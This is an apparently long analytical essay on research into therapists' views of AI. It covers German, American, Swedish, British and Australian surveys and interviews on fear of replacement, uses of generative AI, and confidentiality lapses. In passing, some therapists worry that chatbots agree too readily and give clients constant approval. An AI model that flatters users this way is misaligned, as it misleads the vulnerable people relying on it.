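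Their test does not show whether therapists are more likely than other people to believe that AI cannot replace a therapist, as they hypothesized, because they surveyed only therapists. In their discussion they report finding no difference between psychotherapists and "engineers", but the figure for "engineers" was Frey and Osborne's probability. The chance that an event will happen is not the share of people who expect it. For example, a 10% chance of rain does not mean that 10% of people expect rain.

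The test could not have supported the hypothesis. Fewer than one "yes" was expected, so even if every therapist had answered "no", the difference would not have been significant. We therefore cannot use the test to determine whether therapists are more confident than the public.

The count of one "yes" among 172 therapists is more useful. If they were a random sample, it would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%. But 93% of the therapists who received the email did not finish the survey, and nobody knows how they would have answered. Very few respondents were at the start of their careers, when therapists have the most working years to lose. The survey is good evidence that belief in a machine psychotherapist was rare among established German practitioners, but much weaker evidence about their younger colleagues.

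### Has it already happened?

Before Wagner and Schwind published, two German bodies had publicly disagreed about AI replacing therapists. The German Ethics Council, which advises the country's parliament and government, had said that, in certain contexts and for certain groups, psychotherapy was one of the few areas of medicine where AI-based systems were "already largely or even completely replacing doctors and other healthcare professionals". The German Psychological Society responded with a paper titled "AI-based systems as a substitute for psychotherapy? A definite no!"

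The society argued that the council had mistaken ordinary software for AI. It said most digital health applications followed fixed decision trees. It called such programs "not particularly artificially intelligent" and thought them far too simple to conduct psychotherapy by themselves.

This fairly corrects the council's description, but it doesn't refute the claim about replacement. A therapist can lose work to a decision tree, however unintelligent, if an insurer pays for the tree instead. The argument is also weaker now, because generative AI does not follow a fixed tree.

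The council's claim also has a gap. People who use an app because no therapist is available are not replacing a therapist with it, and the passage that Wagner and Schwind quote includes no cases in which a patient or insurer would otherwise have paid a professional.

Wagner and Schwind thought the council's statement, even without strong evidence behind it, might leave "a bitter aftertaste" among psychotherapists and weaken their professional confidence.

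### American psychologists worry more

The most useful figures on worry come from the American Psychological Association's annual Practitioner Pulse Survey. For the September 2025 survey, the association compiled a list of more than 126,000 licensed psychologists from state records and invited 30,000 of them at random (Petrova, 2025, *Survey reveals rapid adoption of AI tools in mental health care*). Respondents had to hold a doctorate and a licence and be treating patients, and 1,742 completed the survey.

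The association gave its response rate as 6.6%, but 1,742 is only 5.8% of 30,000. A rate of 6.6% would mean 1,980 replies. The difference may be people who replied but were ineligible. The survey screened them out in earlier years, but in 2025 the association gave them their own section. Alternatively, the association may have left undelivered invitations out of the calculation.

Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI* reports that the share of psychologists concerned about job replacement rose from 27% in 2024 to 38% in 2025. The share who had used AI tools at work rose from 29% to 56% over the same period. Other concerns were still more common: data breaches (67%), unanticipated social harm (64%), biased results (63%), a lack of testing (61%) and false or invented output (60%). Overall, 92% of psychologists had at least one concern about AI.

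Journalists have described the 38% in different ways. Becker's Behavioral Health used "job loss" in its headline and "job replacement" in its text, while Petrova wrote that these psychologists worried that AI might eventually make some of their job duties obsolete. A psychologist who expects software to write all her reports could share the worry Petrova describes without fearing for her job. The 38% is therefore best read as the share who worried that AI would take over at least part of their work. Some surely feared losing their whole job, but the percentage does not show how many.

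Sampling error is unlikely to explain the eleven-point increase, because with 1,742 respondents it would shift a figure of 38% by only about two points either way. A change in who responded would also explain little of it. The 2025 sample had the highest share of early-career psychologists in the survey's history, and they may worry more because they have longer careers ahead. But even if their share had grown by ten percentage points and they were 30 points more likely to worry than their older colleagues, the overall figure would have risen by only three points.

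Non-response is harder to rule out. The association invited psychologists at random from the list, but about 94% of those invited did not complete the survey. If news about AI therapy made anxious psychologists more likely to respond in 2025, that would account for part of the rise. The association also surveyed different people each year, so the results cannot show how many individuals changed their minds.

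The two increases do not establish that psychologists began to worry about replacement after trying AI. In 2025, 44% of psychologists had never used AI at work and 38% worried about replacement, so everyone who worried could in principle have been a non-user. Those who did use AI mostly gave it supporting work. For example, KPBS (2025) describes a psychologist named Winkelspecht who has it draft templates for letters to schools and paediatricians, then writes and edits each letter herself.

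Most psychologists also had enough clients. Nearly half had no openings for new patients, and 45% said their patients' symptoms were getting more severe, so their worry is mostly about the future. A full schedule offers some protection, but less for a psychologist whose patients all come through one insurer.

### Psychiatrists, counsellors and social workers in 2026

Early in 2026, NBC's New York station worked with two other professional bodies on surveys about AI. More than 2,000 members of the American Psychiatric Association in the United States and Canada responded between 10 January and 1 February. The association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026) reports that 40% called AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional strategies, 38% said it would make professionals more effective, and 23% were uncertain. These answers are hard to interpret because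 a treatment could be both riskier and more effective.

The association has published conflicting figures on how many psychiatrists use AI. Its press release of 9 April gives 26% for clinical note-taking and 16% for administration, and says that most psychiatrists do not use AI in their practice. The infographic *AI in Psychiatric Practice* (2026) gives 20% and 12%, and says that 40% have not used AI in their practice. The lower figures are the right ones, because a note on the web page *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026) says that the association updated these data in June "with the correct survey results". If only 40% have never used AI, the press release's "most" is also doubtful, unless many psychiatrists tried AI and gave it up.

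The association published no results about replacement. In the closest result, half the psychiatrists said AI would worsen mental health in society at large, while 24% thought it would improve it.

Counsellors were gloomier in the American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026), where nearly 71% of more than 770 professional counsellors expected AI to worsen overall mental health. This doesn't necessarily mean they were pessimistic about their jobs, since more people may need a counsellor if AI makes them lonelier and more distressed.

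The counselling association also states that its respondents agree AI "cannot replace a human therapist". It gives neither the percentage who agreed nor the question they were asked, so the statement can't be compared with the German count. Under the heading "How Consumers are Using AI", the association reports that nearly 48% have used AI in place of a professional counsellor. This figure is doubtful because the only respondents it names are counsellors and psychiatrists, so it may describe what clinicians have seen or heard from clients rather than what the public reported. It is also hard to reconcile with the British study, which found that one in three adults had used generative AI for emotional support of any kind.

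Social work is the largest of these professions, and many social workers provide therapy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a convenience sample of 1,179 social workers in the United States between October 2025 and February 2026, through the National Association of Social Workers and two federal departments. More than half described themselves as clinical social workers or psychotherapists. 73% agreed that AI would play a larger role in social work, and 44% called it a negative development for the profession, while 32% disagreed.

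Borah and colleagues did not ask respondents for predictions about jobs, but some offered them in their final comments. One urged colleagues to resist, predicting both job losses and worse conditions for those who keep their jobs: "wages being further depressed, jobs being eliminated, existing jobs seeing increased workload."

### Worry without belief

The surveys that come closest to measuring an expectation of replacement asked about quite different things.

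| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doraiswamy and colleagues, published 2020 | 791 psychiatrists, 22 countries | Whether AI will fully replace people in a given task | 75% for records, 54% for synthesising information to diagnose |
| Wagner and Schwind, published 2025 | 181 psychotherapists, Germany | Whether AI could eventually replace a human psychotherapist | Probably 1 "yes", 171 "no", 9 "uncertain" |
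| Practitioner Pulse Survey, 2025 | 1,742 psychologists, United States | Concern about job replacement | 38%, up from 27% in 2024 |
| American Psychological Association, April 2026 | Psychologists, United States | Whether patients will one day prefer therapy chatbots to human professionals | 24% said they will |

Therapists can become more worried about AI without becoming more likely to say it will replace them, because a modest risk is enough to worry someone. A psychologist might have put her chance of losing her job to AI within ten years at 2% in 2024 and 15% a year later. She would answer "no" both times if asked whether AI would replace her, but her answer might well change if asked whether she was worried. A yes-or-no question about replacement misses everyone who thinks it unlikely but possible.

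The German question was also about ability. A therapist who answers "no" may still expect her clinic to buy a chatbot, and in many workplaces she doesn't make that decision. Among the social workers who told Borah and colleagues about their role in decisions on AI at work, 42% had no role, 25% could give their opinion but had no final say, and 24% were key decision-makers.

Clients can also choose AI over a therapist. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master's Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026), almost half of the psychologists and students who answered a question about this had clients who used generative AI for their mental health. A psychologist who hears this from many clients may start to worry about her income even if her opinion of the software hasn't improved.

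The American Psychological Association reported that just 24% of psychologists expect patients to prefer chatbots one day, and took this as a sign of confidence in what human relationships offer patients. That reads too much into the figure, because a psychologist could believe that human therapists help people more and still expect patients to prefer a program that never judges them. A psychologist could also expect most patients to settle for a chatbot because they can't afford the human therapist they would prefer. If the German therapists are typical, almost nobody in the profession thinks a machine could do the work, so 24% is a large minority.

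The therapists surveyed may not be typical. The German and American surveys also differ in country, profession and wording, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap between their results. The German survey measured belief in replacement only once, when it was close to zero, so it cannot show whether belief stayed there while worry grew. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same therapists about both belief and worry every year.

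Wagner and Schwind suggest that therapists who feel threatened by AI may protect themselves by rejecting it outright. Some therapists may well react this way, but the survey did not measure fear, so its results don't distinguish therapists who are frightened from those who have looked at the software and found it poor. The theory is also hard to test, because a therapist's answer counts as evidence of threat if she admits that AI could replace her and of defence if she denies it. Wagner and Schwind recommend teaching therapists more about AI while stressing the human qualities that it cannot replace. But telling therapists that they are irreplaceable will not help those who already believe it and fear instead that their employers will choose the cheaper option.

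## Surveys: what therapists use AI for

Therapists who think AI could never do their job may still use it for parts of the job. Between January and March 2026, Blease, Hagström and colleagues surveyed 766 therapists in 30 countries, more than half of them in Germany, for *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (2026). Of these, 418 (54.6%) had deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice. In written comments, therapists were willing to use AI for documentation but wary of it in direct therapeutic work.

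Most users relied on software that wasn't designed for therapy. Of the 418 users, 354 (85%) used ChatGPT and 18% used Google's Gemini. Only eight used Heidi, an AI scribe designed for health care.

Blease and colleagues asked whether therapists had ever used generative AI, so someone who once asked ChatGPT for a worksheet counts the same as someone who uses it before every session. Vernmark and Andersson (2026) asked Swedish psychologists and psychology students how often they used it. Of the 990 who answered, 302 (30.5%) used it for work daily or weekly, more than a third had never used it for work, and roughly a third used it occasionally.

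The Swedish survey had 1,077 respondents, 84% of them licensed psychologists. The Swedish psychologists' association advertised it by email and social media for 41 days (Hlynsson, Vernmark and colleagues, 2026, *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*). The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

### Why the rates differ

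Surveys have reported that between about 30% and almost 60% of therapists use AI, and much of the difference comes from the questions. For *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, Pye, Hazell and colleagues (2026) surveyed 201 psychology staff and trainees in Britain's NHS between March and July 2025 and found a similar spread within this one group. In their clinical role, 21% used generative AI at least weekly and 58% had used it at least once, while 77% had used it in other professional activities.

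Surveys also differ in the period they cover and in what they count as AI. In October 2025, the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, an American credentialing organisation, surveyed 528 people, mostly licensed psychologists. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice*, found that 56.9% had used AI for any work-related purpose in the past six months. This would include preparing a lecture, whereas Blease and colleagues asked only about psychotherapy practice. Their questionnaire, the University of Basel's *AI in Psychological Care*, listed a medical scribe alongside ChatGPT as an example of generative AI, so therapists who used only a scribe could also answer "yes".

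People interested in AI may be more likely to complete a survey about it. An Irish psychotherapy association passed on the invitation from Blease and colleagues under the title *Anonymous global survey on Generative AI in mental health* (2026), so its members knew the subject before they opened the link. Of the 1,055 people who opened it, 73% finished the survey, but therapists with no interest in AI may not have opened the link at all.

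Age is only weakly related to therapists' use of AI. Blease and colleagues found that the odds of having used generative AI fell by about 2.4% with each year of age, which works out at roughly 65% of 30-year-olds and 47% of 60-year-olds in their sample. But the National Register's respondents, who averaged 55 and were seven years older than those of Blease and colleagues, reported slightly more use. Age and type of practice area together explained only about 5% of the variation in who had used AI.

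Use has also grown. *Clinician Perceptions of AI in Care* (Stephenson, Eadie and colleagues) surveyed 62 American mental health professionals between August and November 2024 and found that 43 (69.4%) did not use AI in their practice. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower, but the result agrees with the much larger Practitioner Pulse Survey, in which use almost doubled over the following year.

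### Planning, notes and supervision

For Blease and colleagues, the table gives percentages both of everyone surveyed and of only those who use AI. It also includes *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, in which Johnson, Yang and colleagues asked 278 clinicians how often they had used AI for each task over the past eight weeks. A dash means that no comparable figure was published.

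| Task | Blease and colleagues: share of 418 users (ever) | The same, as a share of all 766 respondents | National Register: share of 294 users (past six months) | Johnson and colleagues: share of all 278 respondents (at least weekly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment planning | 41.9% | 22.8% | – | 28.8% |
| Administration | 41.4% | 22.6% | 24.5% (emails only) | 47.1% |
| Educational materials for clients | 39.7% | 21.7% | 25.2% | 34.5% |
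| Supervision, reflection or guidance | 32.5% | 17.8% | – | 28.8% |
| Session notes | 30.6% | 16.7% | 31.6% | 50.7% (transcribing sessions) |
| Finding information | – | – | 39.5% | 61.5% |

Finding information was also the most common professional use in Sweden. Where surveys offered no such option, other tasks inevitably came first.

Treatment planning was the most common use in the survey by Blease and colleagues. In ICT&health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* (2026), Blease said this contradicted the usual assumption that clinicians mainly want help with paperwork, because planning is "clinical judgment" and "not clerical overflow". But only two more respondents chose planning than administration (175 to 173), and the questionnaire divided paperwork among several options, including administration, session notes and summaries of earlier notes, so a single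 option for paperwork would almost certainly have come first.

Even so, almost a quarter of all respondents had used AI for planning, which is more than clerical help. The survey had no questions about what they typed or whether they checked the answer, so how much judgement they handed over is unknown. A therapist who asked for ten ways to practise small talk and chose two for a client with social anxiety would tick the same box as one who pasted in a case history and adopted the plan that came back.

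Some therapists also use AI to help them understand clients. Pye and colleagues asked people how they used generative AI in their clinical role. Of the 115 who described at least one use, 58 mentioned help with planning, materials for clients or formulation, which is the therapist's working explanation of a client's problems. Diagnosis seems to be a less common use. According to heise online's *AI in psychotherapy*, 8% of AI users in the Practitioner Pulse Survey used it to support diagnosis.

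In the National Register survey, 49% of respondents agreed that it was ethical to use AI to plan treatment, compared with 38% for writing session notes and 30% for writing reports. Privacy may explain this order. A psychologist can ask for a treatment plan for panic disorder without mentioning any client, but a session note is about a particular client.

Therapists often pay a more experienced colleague, a supervisor, to discuss their cases with them. If a therapist takes a difficult case to ChatGPT instead, her supervisor may lose a paid hour, a concern about jobs that using AI for planning does not raise. But therapists may also ask ChatGPT small questions that they would never have paid anyone to answer, and the surveys do not separate the two uses. They also do not show whether the advice was good, and a chatbot that agrees too readily would be a poor supervisor.

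Blease and colleagues found that urban therapists had about 39% lower odds of having used generative AI than rural ones, and suggested that rural therapists might use it more because they have fewer colleagues to consult. But only 97 respondents worked in rural areas, and the overall effect of practice area was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not ask respondents about their access to colleagues.

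In Johnson and colleagues' Australian survey, 37% of respondents used AI at least weekly for their own emotional support. If this is accurate, many clinicians seek support from the same kind of software that worries them when clients use it. But the survey's rates may be too high. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier Australian survey in which only 43% of mental health professionals had used AI at all in the previous six months, while 61.5% of their own respondents used it at least weekly to find information. They recruited partly through social media and entered respondents in a prize draw for gift cards. Blease and colleagues avoided recruiting through social media because they feared that bots would fill in their survey.

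### Physicians use it more

The American Medical Association's press release *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* makes the gap between physicians and therapists look larger than it is. The association's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), describes the 81% behind the headline as "awareness or use" of AI. That figure combines the 72% who used AI for at least one task in their practice with the 9% who were unsure which uses their practice offered.

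The 72% is still well above the 54.6% of therapists in the survey by Blease and colleagues, even though the physicians reported current use and the therapists any past use. But the association asked about all kinds of AI, while Blease and colleagues asked only about generative AI. The association also showed physicians a list of 17 uses, which could remind them of uses they had forgotten. When Blease's group asked British general practitioners about generative AI in 2026, 52% used it in clinical practice, much the same as the therapists.

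Physicians and therapists differ most clearly in record-keeping. In the American Medical Association's survey of physicians, 28% used AI to document billing codes, charts or visits, while 17% of therapists had used it for session notes at least once. Part of the gap may come from what the notes contain, since a therapist's may record an affair or a suicidal thought. Physicians most often used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%), and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

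### Hours saved and details entered

In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 346 of the 418 therapists who used AI (82.8%) said it had reduced their overall work burden. The question allowed only "yes" or "no", so a therapist who saved five minutes on a letter could give the same answer as one who saved a day a week.

Users in the National Register's survey estimated that AI saved them an average of 3.89 hours a week, which the report describes as close to half a day. The median was only two hours, so a minority with large savings pulled up the average. The hours are self-reported, and they are hard to reconcile with the report's figures on frequency. The report says that 18.8% of users used AI weekly and 10.4% daily, which would mean that most used it less than once a week and could hardly have saved two hours every week. The two percentages would make more sense as shares of all respondents.

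The average matters more than the median to an employer, because ten psychologists who save an average of 3.89 hours each free up about one full-time week between them. But 68% of the National Register's respondents worked mainly in private practice, where psychologists can generally decide how to use an extra hour.

Blease told ICT&health that clinicians were "very likely" pasting client details into general-purpose tools, and called this a quiet breach of confidentiality "happening at scale". Her survey did not cover this, but the National Register's did. Of the 294 users, 39 (13.3%) had entered protected health information, the American legal term for identifiable patient data, into an AI tool. The survey gave names, diagnoses and notes as examples. 84.4% had not, and the rest were unsure.

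Twenty-seven of the 39 said their tool complied with HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and 21 had a contract that binds the vendor to protect the data. Four said they had neither, and five were unsure.

The 13.3% may also be too low. In the same survey, 93 users had written session or progress notes with AI, and at least 54 of them did not report entering protected information. Some may have removed every identifying detail first. Others may believe that a note without a name contains no protected information, although a client's job, town and divorce can be enough to identify them.

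Nearly all of the AI users in the National Register's survey (96.6%) reviewed or edited what AI wrote before using it officially. Before using AI with patient data, 41% obtained consent, 27% did not, and the rest said it depended on the circumstances.

Few therapists get help with these decisions. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 18.3% of respondents had attended training on AI in the previous 12 months. In the same period, employers or professional organisations had encouraged 18.1% to use generative AI and prohibited 8.2% from using it. The 81.1% without training is a share of all 766 respondents, many of whom had never used AI in their practice, so ICT&health was wrong to report that more than four in five clinicians were using AI without training.

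### Curiosity, usefulness and threat

Vernmark and Andersson also examined what predicts whether psychologists intend to use generative AI at work. They used multiple regression, which estimates how closely two answers are related among people who are otherwise alike. Curiosity about AI was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.44, followed by the expectation that AI would improve their work, at 0.32.

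The 0.44 figure compares two psychologists who match on everything else in the calculation, including age, gender and private use of AI. If one is more curious by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, the model predicts that her intention to use AI at work will be 0.44 standard deviations higher. Together, the attitudes that Vernmark and Andersson measured explained 39% of the variation in intention beyond what age, gender and private use explained.

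This does not prove that making psychologists curious would make them use AI. A psychologist may become curious because she tried ChatGPT and liked it. Someone who enjoys new technology may score high on both curiosity and intention without either causing the other. The two questions also overlap, since a person who is curious about using something is already close to intending to use it. To establish a cause, researchers could demonstrate AI to a random half of a group of psychologists and compare how much each half used it a few months later.

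Intention is also easier to predict than behaviour. Pye and colleagues tested a model of adoption on their NHS respondents, again using only questionnaire answers. Perceived usefulness, ease of use and colleagues' influence explained 78% of the variation in intention to use generative AI, but only 45% in how often people used it in their clinical role. Some NHS staff gave workplace policies as a reason for not using it, and such policies can block access even for people who want to use it.

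Their survey also bears on Wagner and Schwind's suggestion that therapists reject AI because they feel threatened by it. Pye and colleagues asked respondents whether generative AI would undermine their control over clinical decisions, their influence and their ability to provide good care. Those who felt more threatened intended to use it less, but this link was weak (−0.20) compared with the one between finding AI useful and intending to use it (0.67). Adding threat to the model raised the share of variation in intention it explained only from 78.3% to 78.7%. These figures may understate the importance of threat, because a therapist who feels threatened may also convince herself that the software is useless. Only 71 of the 201 respondents were qualified, and the survey did not ask about job loss. Still, the results give little support to the idea that therapists avoid AI mainly out of fear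 for their professional standing.

Psychologists who already use AI are more optimistic about its place in their profession. In Sweden, positive attitudes toward its future role were mainly associated with current use, private and professional. Respondents rated ethical challenges more negatively than any other future effect they were asked about. In the small American survey of 2024, 10 of 18 users were comfortable with AI tools for assessment and treatment planning, compared with 7 of 43 non-users. Trying AI may reassure people, or those who were never worried may be the first to try it.

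Experience with AI is unlikely to settle every objection, since the Swedish respondents' views also depended on how it would be used. Hlynsson and colleagues report that respondents were more receptive to simulated clients for training than to a digital twin that would talk to real clients on the therapist's behalf.

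## Interviews: where therapists draw the line

Kuang and colleagues interviewed 18 practising American therapists for about an hour each between January and May 2025 to find out why therapists accept AI for some tasks and reject it for others. Most of the therapists trusted generative AI as long as they controlled it. They were warier of it when it was used for clinical judgements or by other people, and they no longer trusted it when they imagined it taking their place with a client.

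### Eighteen volunteers

The researchers recruited therapists through professional mailing lists, LinkedIn, their own contacts and word of mouth. Participants had to be licensed and currently seeing clients. Twenty volunteered, but two missed their interviews. The other 18 each received a $20 gift card. Fourteen of the 18 had ten years' experience or less, so the group was much less experienced than the German therapists in Wagner and Schwind's survey.

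The interviewers asked what participants used AI for, which tasks they would trust it with and how it might affect the relationship with clients. Participants who had never used generative AI first received a link to an American Psychological Association page on its clinical uses and the related ethical guidelines. The page gave them something to discuss, but it may also have suggested some of their worries.

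The lead author went through the transcripts line by line and gave each relevant passage a code, a short label for what the therapist was describing. The team then grouped similar codes into categories and the categories into themes. Two colleagues independently coded some of the same transcripts, and all three met weekly to settle disagreements. The team stopped interviewing when new interviews produced no substantially new codes, a point researchers call saturation.

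If one therapist in ten held a certain view, a random group of 18 would include at least one of them about 85% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85), so most common opinions should have come up. Eighteen people are too few, though, to estimate precisely how common each opinion is. Half of the participants worried that clients would become too immersed in what AI told them, but even in a random sample, nine out of 18 would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 26% to 74% of all therapists.

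The sample was not random, and Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may have been unusually interested in AI. Saturation does not solve this problem, because therapists who ignore advertisements about AI may have objections that no volunteer would raise. The researchers also did not record each participant's school of therapy, so they could not check whether psychoanalysts, for example, are warier than CBT therapists.

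### A transcript he can delete

One participant, who also teaches trainees, uses an AI note-taking tool called Blueprint. He trusts it because he can delete session transcripts from the company's system, which he described as "within my control". He would stop trusting the tool if the company removed that option, and he seemed to dread it becoming a premium feature.

Another participant based her trust in AI on her own skill, saying, "I trust myself to be a good prompter". Kuang and colleagues call this the "hand on the wheel" rule. Therapists had confidence mostly in themselves, and trusted AI when they could choose what went into it, check what came out and delete what they did not want.

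Therapists may have less control than they feel they do. The delete button removes the transcript they can see, but they have to take the company's word for what happens to any copies. Kuang and colleagues point out a subtler problem, that AI may repeat a therapist's own assumptions back to her. Suppose she suspects that a client's headaches come from anger at his mother, and she asks ChatGPT to develop the idea. ChatGPT will probably do so fluently, and she may become surer of her theory without having learned anything new about him.

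Checking AI output against the client's own material is a better safeguard than careful prompting. In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (2026), therapists tried TheraTrack, a tool that summarises the homework clients do between sessions. They saw less risk in it because they remained in charge of the client's care. Some were sceptical at first but came to trust the summaries by deliberately verifying them. Control also included deciding who saw the results, and one therapist did not want clients to read the AI summaries at all.

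Platforms sometimes introduce AI software that neither therapists nor clients asked for. *When the Chart Is Watching Back*, an article in the magazine of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT), imagines a therapist who finishes an online session and opens the client's record to write her note. She finds an AI summary of symptoms, diagnoses and suggested next steps, which nobody had told her or the client to expect. She is expected to review, edit and rate the summary for the platform, with no extra time or pay.

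This therapist can still change every word, so she meets the usual requirement for a "human in the loop". Kuang and colleagues think this requirement is too weak for therapy. Their participants wanted to do the interpreting themselves, but correcting a diagnosis that software has already proposed is closer to editing.

### Hard cases

Kuang and colleagues also found that trust fell as the stakes rose. Participants were comfortable using AI to brainstorm or draft homework, because they could easily catch mistakes. They were much less willing to let it decide what was wrong with a client. The participant who called herself a good prompter would not ask ChatGPT to "conceptualize" her clients, meaning to work out what their problems are and what lies behind them, because, she said, "I rely on people for that."

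The paper's conclusions treat note-taking as a low-risk task, but its findings list official clinical documentation among the high-stakes ones. Four participants used AI for documentation anyway. One participant refused to let a system record her sessions, mainly because she did not understand how it would gather and store her clients' information. She was more concerned about control over the data than about the risk of a bad note.

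Some therapists also use AI for work closer to clinical judgement than the rule implies. One participant described asking it for a three-paragraph case conceptualisation for a client with three anxiety symptoms. The client may have been invented or anonymous, but others reserved this kind of thinking for people.

In Australia, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 12 clinicians from their own professional networks between June and August 2025, before running their survey. Seven had used AI for clinical brainstorming or treatment planning, often when a case was complicated or they felt stuck. A support worker whose clients had "really complex mental health issues" would put the problem into ChatGPT "and see what it comes up with". A psychologist said it sometimes suggested a provisional diagnosis they had not thought of.

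These clinicians turned to AI because the case was hard, but seven of the 12 stressed that users must check its answers. A therapist can want ideas from software without letting it decide a difficult case. But an idea she cannot easily check may still influence her.

### Trusting themselves, doubting others

Participants trusted themselves with AI more than they trusted clients or trainees with it. One therapist with a background in technology trusted herself to keep information confidential, but doubted that a client would be as careful about what to share.

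This conflates confidentiality with privacy. Confidentiality is the therapist's duty, so a client who tells ChatGPT about her own affair risks her privacy but does not breach confidentiality. Therapists' confidence in their own caution is also not always justified, since a few psychologists in the National Register's survey had entered patient data into tools that lacked the required privacy protections.

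The participant who uses Blueprint worried about deskilling among his trainees. He can tell when the software has written a bad progress note because he already knows how to write one, but a trainee who has never learned cannot. The trainee may also get less practice deciding what mattered in a session. This worry is plausible, but nobody in these interviews had compared trainees who used AI with trainees who did not.

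Most participants would rather guide clients' use of AI than forbid it. One suggested asking about it at the first appointment, as therapists already ask about social media. Another trusted her clients who were first responders, because they researched things for themselves and sometimes knew "more about the tool's data flow than I do".

### Celebrities, breathing and approval

The same man who trusts Blueprint with his sessions thought it inappropriate for clients to grow attached to a chatbot in therapy. He compared this attachment to a parasocial relationship, the one-sided bond a fan forms with a celebrity. Fans feel they know the star and grieve when the star dies, although the star never knew them.

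The comparison to a fan's attachment to a celebrity captures the lack of mutual care, but a chatbot, unlike a celebrity, replies to what each client types, at any hour. This could make the attachment both more useful and harder to give up. Another participant asked what it means to have a relationship with a non-human and whether anyone should encourage it, and left both questions open.

One therapist said that when she takes a deep breath, her client unconsciously takes one too, because both have mirror neurons. She said therapy with AI would lose this "neurological component". Therapists call this kind of mutual calming co-regulation.

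Mirror neurons are brain cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Neuroscientists discovered them in macaque monkeys in the 1990s, and in 2010 a team recording from the brains of epilepsy patients found human cells that behaved similarly. These findings fall far short of showing that the cells make a client breathe with her therapist or that empathy depends on them. The therapist's observation has better support than her explanation. People tend to copy one another's movements, and researchers who analysed films of therapy sessions found that clients and therapists moved together more than chance would predict. Findings on whether this helps clients are mixed.

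Kuang and colleagues go further and write that such neural synchronisation is possible only face to face. This is too strong, because in brain-scanning experiments listeners' brain activity has followed a speaker's even when they heard only a recording. A client on a video call can also see the therapist take a deep breath and copy it.

A third participant worried that AI would give clients a constant "thumbs up", when "learning to tolerate not feeling good can often be part of psychotherapy". She feared that clients who got used to this might cut themselves off from other people, who are less agreeable. Her fear was about what AI therapy might become, and a colleague's client had received a rather different response.

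### The advice to apologise

This client had argued with his roommate and asked ChatGPT what to do. It suggested that he apologise, and his therapist said he took the suggestion well. She thought he might have been furious if it had come from her. With a chatbot, she asked, "where does that anger go? It's just a computer, right?" She concluded that AI might be able to challenge a client more directly than a person could, without risking a rupture in the therapy.

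The case counts against the idea that chatbots always side with the user. But it is one therapist's account of one client, and she had not told him to apologise, so the anger she describes is hypothetical. ChatGPT had presumably been given only his side of the argument. Therapists who value repairing ruptures would add that he missed a chance to be angry with her and then repair the relationship.

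Another participant had clients who talked to ChatGPT about their symptoms before a session. She would ask what they had discussed with it and how it had reached its conclusion. She found that this organised clients' thoughts, gave the session a starting point and made them more comfortable talking about their experience. She did not feel ChatGPT had displaced her, because she was still the one who made sense of what clients brought to the session.

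Australian clinicians gave similar examples. One said that some students used ChatGPT to cope because they had no trusted adult, which made it "kind of the last resort". Another said she could not be with her clients around the clock, while AI was already on their phones.

*Relational Mediators* (2025) draws on interviews in China with 12 therapists and 12 clients from marginalised groups, including LGBTQ+ people. Clients described the burden of educating therapists about their identities, and trust and honest disclosure were hard to sustain. The paper proposes another use for chatbots, as go-betweens that might ease these difficulties. For instance, a gay client could use one to prepare an explanation he is tired of giving. It is unclear whether this would bring him closer to his therapist or let the therapist avoid learning about his identity.

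Most interview research comes from richer Western countries. *Health Care Professionals’ Views on the Use of Passive Sensing*, a 2024 review, covers ten earlier studies, one conducted in India and another in both India and the United States. Where therapists are scarce and supervision is expensive, they may draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI differently.

### "A thousand people a day"

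Participants in the American interviews feared that somebody would use AI to do their job, even though they did not think it could. One predicted that insurers would promote AI as "a cheaper, better, quicker fix". Another imagined an insurer's delight that "a chatbot can talk to a thousand people a day".

The therapists also distrusted the companies that make the chatbots. One had seen start-ups on LinkedIn describe their products as assistants, but suspected that the companies meant to replace therapists. Others feared that exaggerated advertising would persuade people that a bot offers the same help as a professional. The therapists were guessing at the companies' intentions, just as they were predicting what insurers would do.

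Kuang and colleagues conclude that their participants were less afraid of losing their jobs than of clients losing human contact. This may well be true, but a therapist can have both fears, and concern for clients is the more respectable one to give an interviewer, so the interviews cannot show which mattered more.

The Australian clinicians said less about money, and only one of the 12 raised corporate or economic pressure. Nine expected AI to supplement therapists, and three thought it could take over certain structured tasks. The two sets of interviews asked different questions, so this does not show that the Australian clinicians worry less about money.

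### Those who have used it and those who imagine it

The most favourable interviews come from therapists who already use AI to write notes. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research in which psychiatrists spent an average of three hours per working day on documentation, which helps explain the appeal. For *AI-Powered Documentation in Mental Health*, Lerhman, Matthews and Goldkind (2026) interviewed 17 licensed therapists who had used the same AI note platform. The therapists reported less paperwork and said they could be more present with clients. Some compared the software's comments on their sessions to a supervisor's feedback. The therapists still worried about confidentiality and AI's effect on their field, and they complained that the software sometimes mixed up speakers.

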